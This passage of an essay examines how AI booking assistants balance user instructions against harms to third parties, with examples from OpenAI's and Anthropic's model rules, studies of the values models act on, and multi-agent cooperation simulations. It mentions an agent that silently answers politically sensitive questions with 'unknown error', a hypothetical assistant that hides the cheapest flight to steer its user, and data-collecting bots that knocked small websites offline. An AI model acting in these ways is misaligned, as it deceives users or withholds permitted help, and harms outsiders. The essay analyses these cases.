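This scheme includes the companies that choose the defaults, whom the Etzionis' division between the law and the owner leaves out, and explicitly allows them to apply their own values. Under the scheme, the travel app in the table could show emissions, hide them, or refuse to list short flights.

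Kirk and colleagues admit they have no full set of principles for deciding which limits belong in which tier. They put illegal content in the top tier but leave open how companies should choose their own restrictions. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), they still describe who decides as a key open question and call the choice of values a matter of power and representation.

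The model's provider has the most power, because every app built on the model inherits its restrictions. Users may not learn that a restriction exists. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running on a Chinese model repeatedly stopped responding with an "unknown error" when they asked about politically sensitive news.

### What developers ask of their models

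Developers now publish some of their restrictions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants a model to "obey user and developer instructions except when they fall into specific categories". Its examples of harmful instructions are requests for ways to self-harm and for help with a violent act. A request to book a wasteful flight resembles neither, so an assistant following this rule would presumably book it.

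OpenAI also wants the assistant to control side effects and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. This guidance is about limiting the damage from the assistant's own errors and does not create a duty to mention emissions. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, along with some small edits, but names none that deal with slight harms to third parties.

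Anthropic relies more on judgment. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harms against benefits, considering how likely and severe a harm is and how many people it affects. Under this approach, Ben's 120 kg counts as a harm, though probably too small a one to outweigh his freedom to choose his own flight.

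The two approaches differ more when many people make the same request. If ten million users a year book flights like Ben's, they save $150 million, add 1.2 million tonnes of CO2 and cause about $222 million in damage. A developer that forbids only specific categories of harm will miss this damage, because no single booking comes close to falling into one. A model that weighs harms could take the total into account, especially since Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the best response for all of them. But weighing harms leaves more to the model's judgment, and therefore to the people who trained it.

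### Which values the models act on

In 2023, Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte asked ChatGPT to respond to 630 political statements. It favoured taxing flights, and its answers were closest to the positions of the Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. The study tested an early model, and questionnaire answers may not show what an assistant would do when asked to book a flight.

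*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models acted in 4,335 tasks across 394 simulated settings. Each task brought two values into conflict without stating the conflict. Psychologists checked the tasks and scoring guides, and another language model scored how far the agent's actions served each value. Models often showed different priorities when they acted than when they answered multiple-choice questions about identical situations.

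Models from different developers behaved much alike. On one standard list of basic values, security ranked among the top three for 10 of the 14 models, and universalism also tended to rank high. Universalism includes tolerance and social justice as well as protecting nature, so a high rank doesn't show that a model would choose a less polluting flight. On another list, privacy came last or second to last for every model.

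The software around a model also changed which values it acted on, and instruction files written to steer the model had a larger effect. A travel company could therefore have a good deal of influence over an assistant it did not build.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, studied how agents behave when given a second objective besides their user's. In 4,500 runs, five models chose working hours for imaginary workers. Each option listed its hours, after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and an overall score. Models told to serve only the worker always chose the highest-scoring option. When the researchers added a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly chose that option, GLM mostly chose less income, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen sometimes chose less and sometimes more.

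Ben's assistant would probably be just as faithful if he asked only for the cheapest flight. If he asked for something "cheap but not too bad for the climate", the result could depend on which company's model he used. He could reduce that dependence by putting a price on carbon. Zhang and colleagues found that models ranked options as intended when they were shown each option's score, but much less reliably when they had to work from a formula, and hardly at all from the raw figures. So the booking software should do the arithmetic. At $185 a tonne, it would show the model a total of $317.70 for the cheaper flight and $310.50 for the cleaner one.

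### Hundreds of assistants at once

Assistants that each serve their own user can leave all the users worse off. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which automated programs competing to collect training data for language models overloaded some small code-hosting websites and knocked them offline.

To study such problems, Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". This produced 9,216 programs, which the researchers could run in large groups without querying the models again.

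Each game lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player kept one unit or contributed it to a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. In a simplified collective-risk dilemma, everyone received a benefit in any round in which at least half the players contributed. In the third game, players harvested a shared resource, such as a forest, and could destroy it permanently in one round if they all harvested intensively.

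In the public goods game, a player loses more by contributing when the group is larger. Everybody gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who contributes one unit in a group of four gets 0.5 back and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the same player gets 0.03 back and loses 0.97.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction to be selfish or collective. Over 2,000 generations, users compared results and tended to copy those whose assistants had earned more. The table gives the averages at the end of the simulation. Welfare runs from 0 percent, the lowest total the players could have earned, to 100 percent, the highest.

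| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The researchers think the likely explanation is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of considerate users, who then do well enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are considerate, an average of one in sixteen randomly formed groups of four will contain only considerate users, but a group of 64 almost never will.

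Models also responded differently when asked to be considerate. Across all possible histories of a short four-player public goods game, the collective programs from Claude and GPT contributed about two-thirds of the time, while Gemini's contributed only 39 percent of the time. In the collective-risk game, groups made up mostly of collective programs kept contributing even after they had enough, which cost them money and helped nobody.

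These results are more a warning than a forecast. The models were small, the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort to save money, and the programs could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The simulated users cared only about their earnings, whereas Anna would not tell her assistant to start wasting fuel because Ben's had saved him $15. But the simulation suggests that users who care less than she does could stop being considerate without anyone persuading them, once they notice that selfish assistants earn more. Willis and colleagues suggest reputations, communication between agents or limits on what agents may do as possible remedies.

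### Serving users or steering them

An assistant that always serves its user could burden other people more than the user would alone. A person searching by hand may take the first reasonable flight because looking further isn't worth the trouble. An assistant can compare hundreds of routes in a minute and will sometimes find a detour that saves $15. It also spares the user the effort of searching, which used to limit how many such savings people pursued.

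A developer could prevent this by training its assistant to favour cleaner flights. Korinek and Balwit warn that although a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the problem of social alignment, a supposed altruist who is wrong about what society wants becomes a dictator. Developers have often had little evidence of what society wants. Kirk and colleagues report that in one early project five contractors supplied half of the human feedback used for training, and that in another about 20 workers supplied 80 percent. Gabriel and colleagues expect the public to keep asking developers who gave them the right to decide.

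Dissatisfied users can switch to another company's assistant, but this helps less if the models share most of their priorities, as those in Dong's tests did. Users also may not notice the steering. If Ben's assistant leaves out the $240 flight, he can't tell whether it did so for the climate or because another airline pays the developer a commission.

The seriousness of the second worry depends on what Ben asked for. If he asks for the cheapest flight and the assistant hides it, the assistant has deceived him, even if it did so for a good cause. If he asks only for "a flight to Lisbon", the developer has to choose a default order for the results, and sorting by price influences Ben as much as sorting by emissions.

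In both cases the assistant could add one line showing the emissions next to the price and let Ben decide. A legislature could require every travel assistant to do this, which would make it a matter of law rather than company policy and answer the complaint that nobody voted for it. But Ben may well ignore the line, and then the people harmed by his flight are no better off.

A carbon charge would work even if Ben ignored it. Korinek and Balwit list taxes among the ways to achieve social alignment, and a tax suits this case because the assistant is good at finding low prices. If the charge were above $125 a tonne, the cleaner flight would be cheaper. The assistant would then book it because Ben had asked for the cheapest flight, and its developer would not need a view on the climate.
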